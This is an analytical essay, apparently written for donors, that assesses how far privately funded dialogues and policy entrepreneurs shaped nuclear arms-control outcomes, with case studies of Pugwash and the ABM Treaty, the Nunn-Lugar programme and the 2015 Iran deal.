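The argument from leverage is that even a small chance of success could justify a grant if the success is large enough. Governments have armies, laws and intelligence services that no donor could buy, and much larger budgets than philanthropies. Toma estimated that the US government spent $63.4 billion a year on nuclear issues. Redirecting 0.1% of that for one year would shift about $63 million, roughly 317 times a $200,000 grant. If the redirected money did as much good per dollar as the grant money would have done elsewhere, a grant of that size with a 1-in-317 chance of causing the shift would break even.

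The calculation is easy to abuse. The size of a budget shows how much a change would be worth, but not how likely a grant is to cause it. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the same grant would lose nearly all its expected value. The change must also be an improvement that would not have happened anyway. If a grant had a 2 percent chance of moving policy in a good direction and a 1 percent chance of moving it equally far in a bad one, the risk of harm would cancel half the expected benefit. Founders Pledge warns that work on great power conflict often carries large risks of harm, and recommends choosing projects where those risks are small.

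Founders Pledge argues that dialogues have extra leverage because they reach several governments at once. That is true when a change by any one government would help, but many of its own examples require more than one to change. If only one country makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, terrorists can buy from a company in another. If only one country stockpiles medical defences, its rival may suspect that it is preparing to attack. When two governments must both act, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both act is 1 percent. A dialogue could raise that chance by linking the two decisions, so that each government acts because it expects the other to. That expectation is the p of the security dilemma, and a dialogue can raise it only if both governments believe what they hear.

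Big budgets would make a small change in policy very valuable, but they also pay the agencies and contractors with the most reason to resist one. Founders Pledge's biggest concern about great power competition is tractability, meaning whether anyone can make progress on the problem. States have strong incentives to compete, and people within them gain from encouraging competition.

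## The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Historians often use process tracing to judge whether a dialogue changed policy, because they cannot rerun the Cold War without its scientists' conferences to see whether the same treaties would have followed. They test a causal claim about a single case by using documents and interviews to check whether each step in the chain took place. For each step, they ask what evidence it should have left and whether they would find the same evidence if the claim were false.

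If American scientists changed Soviet minds, they must have met the Soviet scientists before those minds changed. Evidence of those meetings is therefore necessary, but it proves little. Minutes in which a Soviet leader repeats an argument and names the scientist who taught it to him would be nearly decisive, but such evidence is rare. Most documents are much weaker evidence. Suppose historians would find a certain letter 80 percent of the time if a dialogue had mattered, and 60 percent of the time if it had not. Finding the letter should then raise the estimated probability that the dialogue mattered from 50 percent to only about 57 percent.

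Scholars have applied this method most thoroughly to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such groups mattered, and that American scientists at Pugwash started a chain of persuasion that reached the Soviet leadership. Many observers think these groups had a negligible influence on the Cold War.

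Donors who cite the case as a model for dialogue rely on up to six claims: that the meetings produced new ideas, that they changed participants' minds, that those minds would not have changed otherwise, that participants then influenced their governments' policy, that the contacts built trust between the two sides, and that the resulting policy made the world safer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

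### Who came and who paid

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They were answering a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others urged scientists to confer about the hydrogen bomb. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate with an estate in the village, hosted them.

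According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. The organisers then broke with him because his anti-war activities had come to look pro-Soviet, especially to Americans, and they feared losing their reputation for neutrality. A private Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of the third and fourth conferences, which suited the Austrian government because it wanted to make the country a hub of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s each host country's national science academy paid for the conference, while private donors, who mostly preferred to stay anonymous, helped fund the other activities. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash until 1973, described its early budget as a "shoestring". To save on travel, he and his colleagues held meetings alongside large scientific conferences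 that many participants were already attending.

This history limits how much credit private funders can claim. Eaton's money mattered most at the start, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s, when they were arguing about missile defence, academies were paying for the main conferences, and several of those academies answered to communist governments. If the talks did change Soviet policy, Eaton deserves credit for helping to create the network, but he did not pay for the discussions of missile defence.

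### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile or warhead. Soviet officials treated defending their own population almost as a moral duty, but American critics thought that a nationwide defence would make both countries less safe, for two reasons.

One concern about missile defense was the arms race. An attacker can overwhelm interceptors with extra warheads or cheap decoys, so a country that sees its rival building a shield will probably build more missiles. The other concern was that a shield rewards striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side also has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. If that side waits and its rival fires everything, 900 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 850 of the rival's warheads, the rival can fire back only 150, and 50 get through. The shield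 is nearly useless against a full attack but very useful to the side that strikes first. In a crisis, both sides would know this, so each would have more reason to fire first.

The rival's likely response, building more warheads, shows how the two problems make each other worse. For another 100 warheads to survive such a first strike, which would destroy 85 percent of its force on the ground, the rival would need about 667 more. A modest defence could therefore prompt a much larger increase in offensive weapons.

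### How Soviet scientists changed their minds

American experts had worked out this argument at home before they took it to Pugwash to persuade their Soviet colleagues. The case therefore does not support the idea that dialogues generate new solutions.

Their most important convert was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who led the Soviet delegation. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994), Rotblat recalled that Millionshchikov defended the Soviet plans at a conference in India, listened to the American case and did not give way. At Venice the following year, he pressed the Americans for details of how defences would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that he was collecting answers to the objections of Soviet generals: "In Russia he took our position. In our meeting, he took their position!" According to Rotblat, Millionshchikov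 accepted the American view completely a little later.

Rotblat was speaking about thirty years later and had not witnessed what Millionshchikov said in Moscow. He thought the Indian meeting took place in 1965, but Kraft and colleagues date the Venice conference to that year, which puts the meeting in India in 1964. The American physicist von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, also places the key conversations in 1964, and says that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, then helped to persuade their government. Two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind thought that informal talks during 1964 had persuaded him, somewhat earlier than Rotblat remembered. The witnesses disagree about when Millionshchikov changed his mind, but agree on how his view changed and whom he had talked to beforehand.

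The evidence also includes a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues in the 1980s, when an American missile shield was again under discussion. According to von Hippel (2013), the committee recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would only start an arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The committee wanted American help against the new programme, so it had a reason to exaggerate the Americans' earlier influence. Even so, the evidence that the talks changed participants' minds is strong.

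The evidence that those minds would have stayed the same without Pugwash is weaker. Soviet scientists could read American journals, and some Soviet citizens who never attended a conference came to oppose missile defence through reading and thinking for themselves, though they seem to have been unusually independent. But American articles discussed American interests, whereas an American at a conference could explain why a shield would be bad for the Soviet Union and answer objections over several years. The meetings therefore probably made a difference.

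Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, found that scientists could not influence policy through large conferences alone and needed smaller, more effective forms of contact. Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow proposed a joint study group on arms control. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Kubbig credits the group and Pugwash together with a radical change in the Soviet position on missile defence. The group's members might never have met without the conferences.

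The scientists also came to trust one another. Rotblat remembered Artsimovich and a few others speaking openly against official Soviet views, even though KGB officers travelled with the delegation. Time reported that Millionshchikov played Frisbee with Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Russia, at a later conference in Sochi. No evidence has emerged that this trust spread to the two governments, or that they used Pugwash to tell each other about their plans for missile defence. The case supports the claim that dialogue builds relationships, but only among participants.

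### From the scientists to the Soviet leaders

The small group that made the decision in Moscow included party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control. Evangelista shows that the Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to these men. Soviet leaders also followed the talks, and in 1967 they noticed when a leading scientist and a military official in their own delegation disagreed over missile defence at a conference. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the joint study group.

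Access is necessary for influence but does not prove it. Historians have very little evidence that any scientist put the case against missile defence to a Soviet leader. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives, but according to notes of a conversation with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), the archives held less than one might hope. The Soviet system was so secretive that missing documents are weak evidence that nothing was said, but nobody has found the kind of record that would come close to settling the question.

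One document does connect the conferences to the treaty. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a September 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy, from Millionshchikov's papers. In it, Millionshchikov lists agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and four others. The conferences had this influence, he writes, because participants who knew the problems well could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with them.

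Millionshchikov was in a good position to know, but he was reporting on fifteen years of his own movement's work, four months after the two countries signed the treaty. He would probably have claimed some credit for Pugwash whether or not it had been decisive, and crediting it with a role in six agreements seems generous. The report is good evidence that Soviet participants briefed officials, but only slight evidence that the briefings changed a decision.

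Soviet policy did change. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) history of the treaty, the United States proposed strict limits on missile defences in 1967. The Soviet Union did not accept, and replied that any talks should also cover offensive weapons. By 1970 it had accepted an American proposal to allow defences only around the two capitals. It then wanted to negotiate about defences alone, while the United States now insisted on including offensive weapons.

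The shift fits Evangelista's account, although it came several years after Millionshchikov changed his mind. Advice may not matter until leaders face a decision, and formal talks began only in November 1969. Soviet officials also began to use the American argument, in public and in private. They may have believed it, or found it a convenient way to show Washington that they were ready to negotiate.

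### Other explanations of the treaty

Soviet leaders had several reasons to sign the treaty that did not depend on Pugwash. Their missile defence projects had failed, and the technology was judged unworkable in internal assessments. If Brezhnev and Kosygin believed those assessments, they were giving up almost nothing. They also badly wanted an arms agreement that would improve relations with Washington. Evangelista, in a 2023 presentation, also cites the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. American officials made the case against missile defence directly to the Soviet government, so its leaders would have heard it even if no scientist had passed it on.

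Evangelista believes some Soviet optimism about missile defence remained, and that no other motive was strong enough to explain the decision to sign the treaty. If he is right, the scientists' warnings could have been decisive. But if the leaders had already given up on missile defence, they would probably have signed without the warnings. The surviving evidence does not show which account is correct.

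The technical explanation isn't completely separate from Pugwash, however. The Americans argued both that defences would not work and that they would be dangerous, and the Soviet scientists' letter of the 1980s mentions both points. Some of the technical doubts in Moscow may therefore have come from the same conversations, though Soviet engineers whose own systems had failed needed less help from the Americans to conclude that defences would not work.

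Pugwash also explains little about the American side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces the American proposals to money, domestic politics and competition. President Lyndon Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and he wanted to avoid an expensive race to build missile defences. His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted to build some defences, and in 1969 his administration proposed the Safeguard system, with a dozen major sites. The Senate approved money for its first phase only when the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie.

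That vote made Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, doubt that Congress would pay for more than two sites in the near future. Although they thought American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build, they now supported a treaty that would hold Moscow to the same level. When senators later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon tried to get four American sites for every Soviet one. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency also supported a treaty, but they wanted strict limits because they thought missile defence was dangerous.

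These explanations matter to a donor because they affect the estimated chance that Pugwash changed the outcome. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that Soviet leaders had already given up on missile defence and would have signed without the scientists. If they had not, suppose there was a 60 percent chance that the scientists tipped the decision. The chance that Pugwash made the difference would then be 30 percent. Historians could defend much higher or lower figures, but only an estimate of this kind measures the dialogue's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

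A sceptic can fairly object that a movement with such odds is a poor example of a great success, particularly if it only pushed leaders towards a treaty they already favoured. Its defenders can reply that Pugwash could have mattered without being essential to the treaty. On their account, any effect the talks had came from making Soviet leaders more eager for strict limits. Without the talks, hard bargaining might still have led Moscow to accept an American proposal. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes that the scientists were one cause among several. The evidence that they changed government policy is weak, though it points in their favour.

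### Whether the treaty made war less likely

The treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site apiece. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where its system has been inactive since 1976.

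The treaty's direct effect on the arms race was probably small. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country was close to a defence that could stop a full attack. The political effect may have been larger. The treaty was part of the first package of agreements limiting the two powers' long-range nuclear forces, and it made later negotiations easier. Both governments had also accepted, at least outwardly, that each was safer if the other could retaliate. Limits were a sensible goal given what scientists knew in the 1960s, when both countries were working on defences and either might have succeeded. This gives some support to the claim that the dialogue improved policy, but much less than the treaty's fame suggests.

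### The black-box proposal

Pugwash did produce a new idea in the negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests. Distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying. At the London conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. The host country would install them, and an international body would later collect and analyse the recordings. Better data from inside the country would leave fewer suspicious events for foreigners to inspect.

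The proposal quickly reached governments. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections and later reduced this to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number. In 1963 they agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The treaty left underground testing legal, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

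Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, calls Pugwash "instrumental" in achieving the test ban and gives Rotblat particular credit. Millionshchikov's 1972 list also includes the ban. The black boxes cannot justify that credit, because the final treaty avoided the problem they were meant to solve. They may have helped keep the negotiations going, but that is harder to check. Rotblat came to think that the argument over the number of inspections was a pretext, and that the US Senate would not have accepted a complete ban even if Moscow had agreed to the terms. If he was right, the scientists had found a good technical answer to a mainly political dispute. American scientists did set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986, but through a separate project.

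### What a famous success can teach

Scholars study Pugwash partly because it is famous, and it is famous partly because treaties followed and because it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. This creates a selection effect, since remembered dialogues differ from forgotten ones. Researchers cannot tell from the history of Pugwash whether one dialogue in ten had such an influence or one in a thousand. To estimate the rate, they would need a list of all major dialogues, including those that achieved nothing.

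A single case is more useful for showing how influence works, because historians can trace it from person to person. The case also gives a rough idea of how much a very successful dialogue can achieve, which matters to donors who expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. Kubbig identifies three conditions behind the success of Pugwash: an important subject raised at the right moment, lasting networks, and a search for common interests. These are plausible, but without studying failed dialogues, nobody can tell whether they met the same conditions.

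Evangelista is cautious about applying the lessons to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were rare, which made each one valuable, whereas Chinese and American experts have many ways to meet. China's economy has been growing relative to America's, while the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, so the cost of weapons may worry Beijing less. He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that their Soviet counterparts had.

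The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. Laird's allies had made sure that it permitted research and included a right to withdraw, because they regarded it as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. By the late 1990s many of their successors thought both were ready, and they worried about missiles from smaller hostile states. Russia wanted to keep the treaty and refused to amend it to allow the new American defences. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, which President Vladimir Putin called a "mistake". The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia withdrew from START II, an agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

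## Policy entrepreneurs in the Nunn-Lugar programme and the Iran nuclear deal

Mikhail Millionshchikov turned against missile defence several years before his government did. The political scientist John Kingdon gave a general explanation for such delays in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that a good proposal can go unused for years because officials take it up only when they are worried about a problem it would solve and political conditions let them act, and these periods are usually short.

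In Kingdon's account, three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see something as a problem because of crises or new statistics. Specialists argue over proposals and keep the ones that look workable and affordable. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians will support. A policy entrepreneur may promote one proposal for years and then, when an opening comes, present it as the answer to whatever officials are worried about. Kingdon thought the successful ones had some claim to a hearing, good political connections and great persistence.

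A donor who accepts this account should fund proposals and relationships before anyone wants them, since an opening may close before researchers can finish a new study. But a donor can also use this reasoning to defend a failing grant indefinitely, by saying that the opening has not come yet. Kingdon also studied domestic policy in one country, whereas an agreement between rivals needs favourable politics in both countries at once.

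American foundations backed policy entrepreneurs in two well-documented cases. The Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and a 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

### Carnegie's programme before 1991

Carnegie Corporation began its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, a year after the psychiatrist David Hamburg became the foundation's president. The programme paid for research on arms control and for cooperation between American and Soviet experts. With the MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations, Carnegie also supported a group of scientists from both countries who worked out arms-control options for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

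MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. With this money and Carnegie's, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford developed an idea they called cooperative security, under which the two powers would be open with each other about their nuclear materials and reduce their arsenals together.

The foundations also paid for access to politicians. Carnegie and W. Alton Jones funded a series of dinners in Washington for experts and officials, and Carnegie and MacArthur funded week-long seminars for members of Congress at the Aspen Institute. Through such meetings, the researchers came to know Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long interest in foreign policy.

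### How the Nunn-Lugar Act passed

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards, Nunn attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where a participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the Soviet arsenal of about 27,000 nuclear weapons under central control. Many of those weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were about to become independent.

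Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, proposed using defence money to help store and dismantle Soviet weapons. Their proposal also covered humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories and housing for retired Soviet officers. The White House gave it little support, and many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

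By then four Soviet officials and defence analysts had come to Washington to ask for help. One of them, deputy atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, told a group of senators in late October that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons safely. On 19 November, Hamburg brought three of the foundation-funded researchers to meet Nunn and Lugar. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, his team's new study of how control over the weapons could fail if the country broke up. Afterwards he stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides.

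Carter repeated his briefing two days later at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. On 25 November, twelve days after Nunn and Aspin had given up, the Senate voted 86–8 to provide $500 million. The final law, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 12 December, allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million from its existing budget.

### How much credit the foundations deserve

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* credits the Harvard study with leading to the law. The historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, tested that claim against the recollections of people involved and the work of other scholars. The best evidence for the claim is how quickly opinion in Congress changed. Congress would not support one proposal, but after the researchers briefed senators, the Senate passed a similar one by a huge majority. Nunn and Lugar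 called it the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the briefing's effect because other things changed too. Nunn had replaced a Democratic co-sponsor with a Republican, and he and his new co-sponsor had narrowed the bill to weapons, which made it harder for opponents to call it foreign aid. Senators had also heard from the Soviet visitors. The sponsors of the first proposal withdrew it, so there is no recorded vote to show how many senators opposed it.

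Some of these changes may themselves have depended on the grants. Richard Combs, an aide to Nunn who helped draft the bill, recalled that Carter's briefing impressed Lugar, who then agreed to join the effort. If Combs is right, the foundations also helped produce the bipartisan sponsorship. Lugar, however, recalled that he had been following the issue and went to Nunn to offer help. Two of the visitors, Sergei Rogov and Andrei Kokoshin, worked at a Moscow institute that took part in a Carnegie-funded research consortium, though nothing suggests that Carnegie arranged their trip.

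Soskis draws heavily on Sara Kutchesfahani's 2010 doctoral thesis at University College London. Kutchesfahani argues that a network of American and Soviet experts persuaded Congress, and that Hamburg was important because he connected the experts to the senators. She also gives the Soviet visitors much of the credit for conveying the urgency. One American expert told her, "None of this would have happened without Russian involvement." Soskis doubts only her suggestion that the visitors taught the senators to present the aid as a matter of American security, since American researchers were already presenting it that way.

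The senators were already worried without a foundation's prompting. Carter and William Perry, who led the Stanford team, later wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were working on a similar plan when the researchers came to brief them. In a doctoral thesis on the programme, Newman also argues that Congress was decisive in shaping it and carrying it out. A former Harvard staff member told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the meeting to promote any particular programme. The staff member thought that Congress might have lacked the content for a law without the Harvard study, but that the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators.

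Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, so a failure in November would have meant waiting until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Those months could have been worth a lot. Suppose the grants brought the law forward by six months, there was a 0.5 percent chance each month of someone stealing or losing a weapon, and the programme cut this risk by a fifth. The grants would then have lowered the chance of a theft or loss by 0.6 percentage points, a large return on several million dollars. But if the programme needed a year to become effective, the six months gained fell in 1993, when the danger may already have been lower than in 1992.

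The foundations kept helping after the law passed. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to restore several items from the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal, including housing for officers. Under President Bill Clinton, Carter became the assistant secretary of defence responsible for the programme, and Perry became secretary of defence. Carnegie had spent years supporting people who now ran the policy they had proposed, although no donor could have planned that outcome in 1983.

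### What the programme dismantled

Congress spent more than $10 billion on the programme over 25 years. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives official totals up to May 2013.

| | Held in the former Soviet Union, about 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
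| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

Jane Wales, who worked on the subject at Carnegie, said the "deactivated" warheads were separated from their missiles and taken to secure sites in Russia, which does not necessarily mean they were destroyed. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 the programme also helped remove 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 weapons.

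In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called on Congress to end the Nunn-Lugar programme. It said the Pentagon had achieved very little and had spent money on side projects such as officers' housing. Its more serious charge was that American money freed up Russian military funds for new weapons and the war in Chechnya.

Later results partly answer the first criticism. Carter's January 1992 plan put dismantling third of five stages, after the two governments had listed the weapons and moved them to safer sites, so slow early progress did not mean the programme had failed. The programme could save the Russian military money only on work it would have paid for anyway. If the United States spent $100 million scrapping submarines, and Russia would otherwise have spent $30 million on the same work, the programme freed $30 million for other uses. Mikhailov's appeal for help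 suggests that Russia would have left much of the work undone. The criticism about savings applies better to housing, which the Russian army needed anyway.

The foundations should not be credited with all the reductions in the table. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in the 1991 START treaty to cut their long-range weapons, so Russia would have had to scrap some of these missiles and bombers even without American money. If the grants mainly led to an earlier start, as Soskis suggests, the foundations should be credited with the difference that starting earlier made.

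Cooperation lasted more than twenty years and then ended mostly on Russia's initiative. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the programme's main agreement, which expired in June 2013. The May 2013 figures were the last update to the scorecard, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. A narrower arrangement allowed some nuclear security work to continue. But relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and late that year Russia told the United States that it would end most of the remaining work. The programme continues in other countries, where it deals with infectious disease as well as weapons.

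### The Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Iran Project

In the Iranian case, donors first funded contact with Iranians and later funded persuasion in the United States. The United States had cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 1980, after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. In autumn 2001 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, and the United Nations Association of the USA, then led by the retired diplomat William Luers, began planning unofficial talks with Iranians. Participants met 14 times between December 2002 and 2008, mostly in Stockholm.

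Randa Slim, who was an adviser to the fund, reviewed the meetings for it in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)* (2010). She reports that the same core group attended every meeting and that the Americans had access to senior officials in the White House, the State Department and Congress, whom they consulted before meetings and briefed afterwards. The American organisers also regularly briefed Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, and some participants met Iranian presidents and foreign ministers visiting the United States. Thomas Pickering, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, told The Arab American News that each side kept its own officials informed and that the Bush administration "did not discourage us."

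In 2009 the organisers set up the Iran Project, which worked more openly to change American policy. According to Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Iran Project*, the group published policy papers, held meetings for specialists and journalists, and lobbied both the administration and Congress. Luers led it with Pickering, fellow former ambassador Frank Wisner, nuclear specialist Jim Walsh and Stephen Heintz, the fund's president. The main donor was therefore helping to run the project, which went further than Hamburg's role as a host and go-between in 1991. The Iran Project cost $4.3 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Gestating an Iran Deal*.

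A memo among Hillary Clinton's released emails shows how close the group came to the decision-makers. In *Toward a New Policy on Iran*, Heintz, Luers and colleagues (2010) urged her, as secretary of state, to ask President Barack Obama for permission to open direct relations, and suggested starting with a letter of congratulations to Iran's new foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi. They wrote that relations with Iran were "never ripe for an opening", but that waiting carried a high risk. The group was trying to persuade the government to create an opening rather than waiting for one, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do.

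### Whether the talks led to the deal

Official contacts began through the government of Oman. Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015) describes low-level preparatory meetings between American and Iranian officials, followed in March 2013 by secret higher-level talks under William Burns, the deputy secretary of state. In June 2013 Iranians elected the more moderate Hassan Rouhani as president, and he made Mohammad Javad Zarif foreign minister. The United States, Iran and five other powers reached a final agreement in July 2015.

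In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015), Burns gave economic pressure much of the credit for the timing. By early 2013, Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by half. He said there were still many reasons for scepticism, but that this began to change after Rouhani's election. The US Institute of Peace's *Engaging Iran* also treats the election and Zarif's appointment as the opening. These explanations leave little that an American foundation could have caused, since it did not impose the sanctions or choose Iran's president.

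The fund's claim is more modest than Carnegie's about Nunn-Lugar. In April 2015, after negotiators had agreed the outline of the deal, Heintz said in *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal* that philanthropy had "contributed in a meaningful way" by supporting talks that would not otherwise have happened. USIP's *Track II Diplomacy* notes that the Pugwash Conferences also held four meetings in 2008 that included serving Iranian officials and former American ones. But few other groups in contact with Iranians could have matched the Iran Project's access in Washington.

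The dialogue might have mattered in two ways, one of which was through the people involved. Zarif was Iran's ambassador to the United Nations from 2002 to 2007, and the organisers briefed him in that role, so he knew prominent Americans long before he negotiated with their government. This may have made him a better judge of what Washington would accept, but his authority to negotiate depended on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

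The other was through ideas. In a 2008 article in the *New York Review of Books*, Luers, Pickering and Walsh proposed allowing Iran to enrich uranium on its own soil if an international consortium ran the plants. The United States then opposed any enrichment by Iran. The 2015 agreement allowed it under strict limits and inspection, but in plants run by Iran rather than a consortium. Iran had always insisted on enriching at home, so American officials did not need the article to think of the idea, although three respected authors may have made it easier to defend in Washington.

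By the standards of process tracing, this is good evidence of access and weak evidence of influence on the decision.

### Ploughshares and the "echo chamber"

The fund also supported a campaign that the Ploughshares Fund began in 2010 to build American support for a deal. It provided most of the campaign's $4 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors. Ploughshares raises money from other donors and gives grants to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

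Ploughshares' grants became controversial in May 2016. In a *New York Times Magazine* profile, Obama's adviser Ben Rhodes said of the campaign for the Iran deal, "We created an echo chamber." He said groups like Ploughshares had helped deliver the White House's message. *Nonprofit Quarterly* also quotes him as saying that officials had tested "how to use outside groups like Ploughshares, the Iran Project, and whomever else."

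The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Group that helped sell Iran nuke deal also funded media*, an Associated Press report, listed grants Ploughshares made in 2015. The largest, $576,500, went to J Street, a liberal Jewish group that campaigned for the deal. The National Iranian American Council received more than $281,000. The Arms Control Association, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council together received $690,000 for analysis, briefings and media work on Iran and for other nuclear projects. Princeton University received $70,000 to support the work of a former Iranian nuclear spokesman, and National Public Radio (NPR) received $100,000 for reporting on subjects that included Iran's nuclear programme. These grants total about $1.7 million, a third of which went to J Street.

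Critics objected to the lobbying and the payments to journalists. *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber*, from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked the White House and its friends in the media and think tanks for presenting war as the only alternative to the deal. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, said NPR had refused to interview him while repeatedly giving airtime to a Democratic supporter of the deal. NPR replied that it had no record of his requests and named several Republicans it had put on the air.

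NPR's ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen, and a colleague reviewed 254 stories in a week and found the coverage balanced, according to Poynter (2018), a journalism institute. The Daily Herald's *NPR ombudsman has issues with funding by pro-Iran deal group* quotes her conclusion that "There was no pay for play." But NPR had failed to disclose the grant in several relevant stories. One of them, from March 2015, quoted two experts with links to Ploughshares without telling listeners that the same donor supported both the experts and the station. NPR later tightened its disclosure rules.

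Ploughshares had invited some of this criticism. In its 2015 annual report, its chairwoman, Mary Lloyd Estrin, wrote that civil society had played an "absolutely critical role" in "tipping the scales" towards the deal. The votes in Congress make that hard to believe. In September 2015, senators voted 58 to 42 in favour of advancing a resolution against the agreement, two votes short of the 60 required. But Obama would have vetoed the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Opponents would have needed nine more senators, and about twenty more members of the House than the 269 who voted against approving the deal. Ploughshares' grantees may have won over two senators and spared Obama an embarrassing veto, but it is much less likely that they saved the deal.

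Rhodes's remarks also describe an unusual kind of policy entrepreneur. Carter's team brought senators a study that helped them write a law, but by 2015 the White House had already chosen its policy and wanted outside groups to promote it. A donor who pays for this promotion may help protect a good agreement, but cannot also claim to have supplied independent advice.

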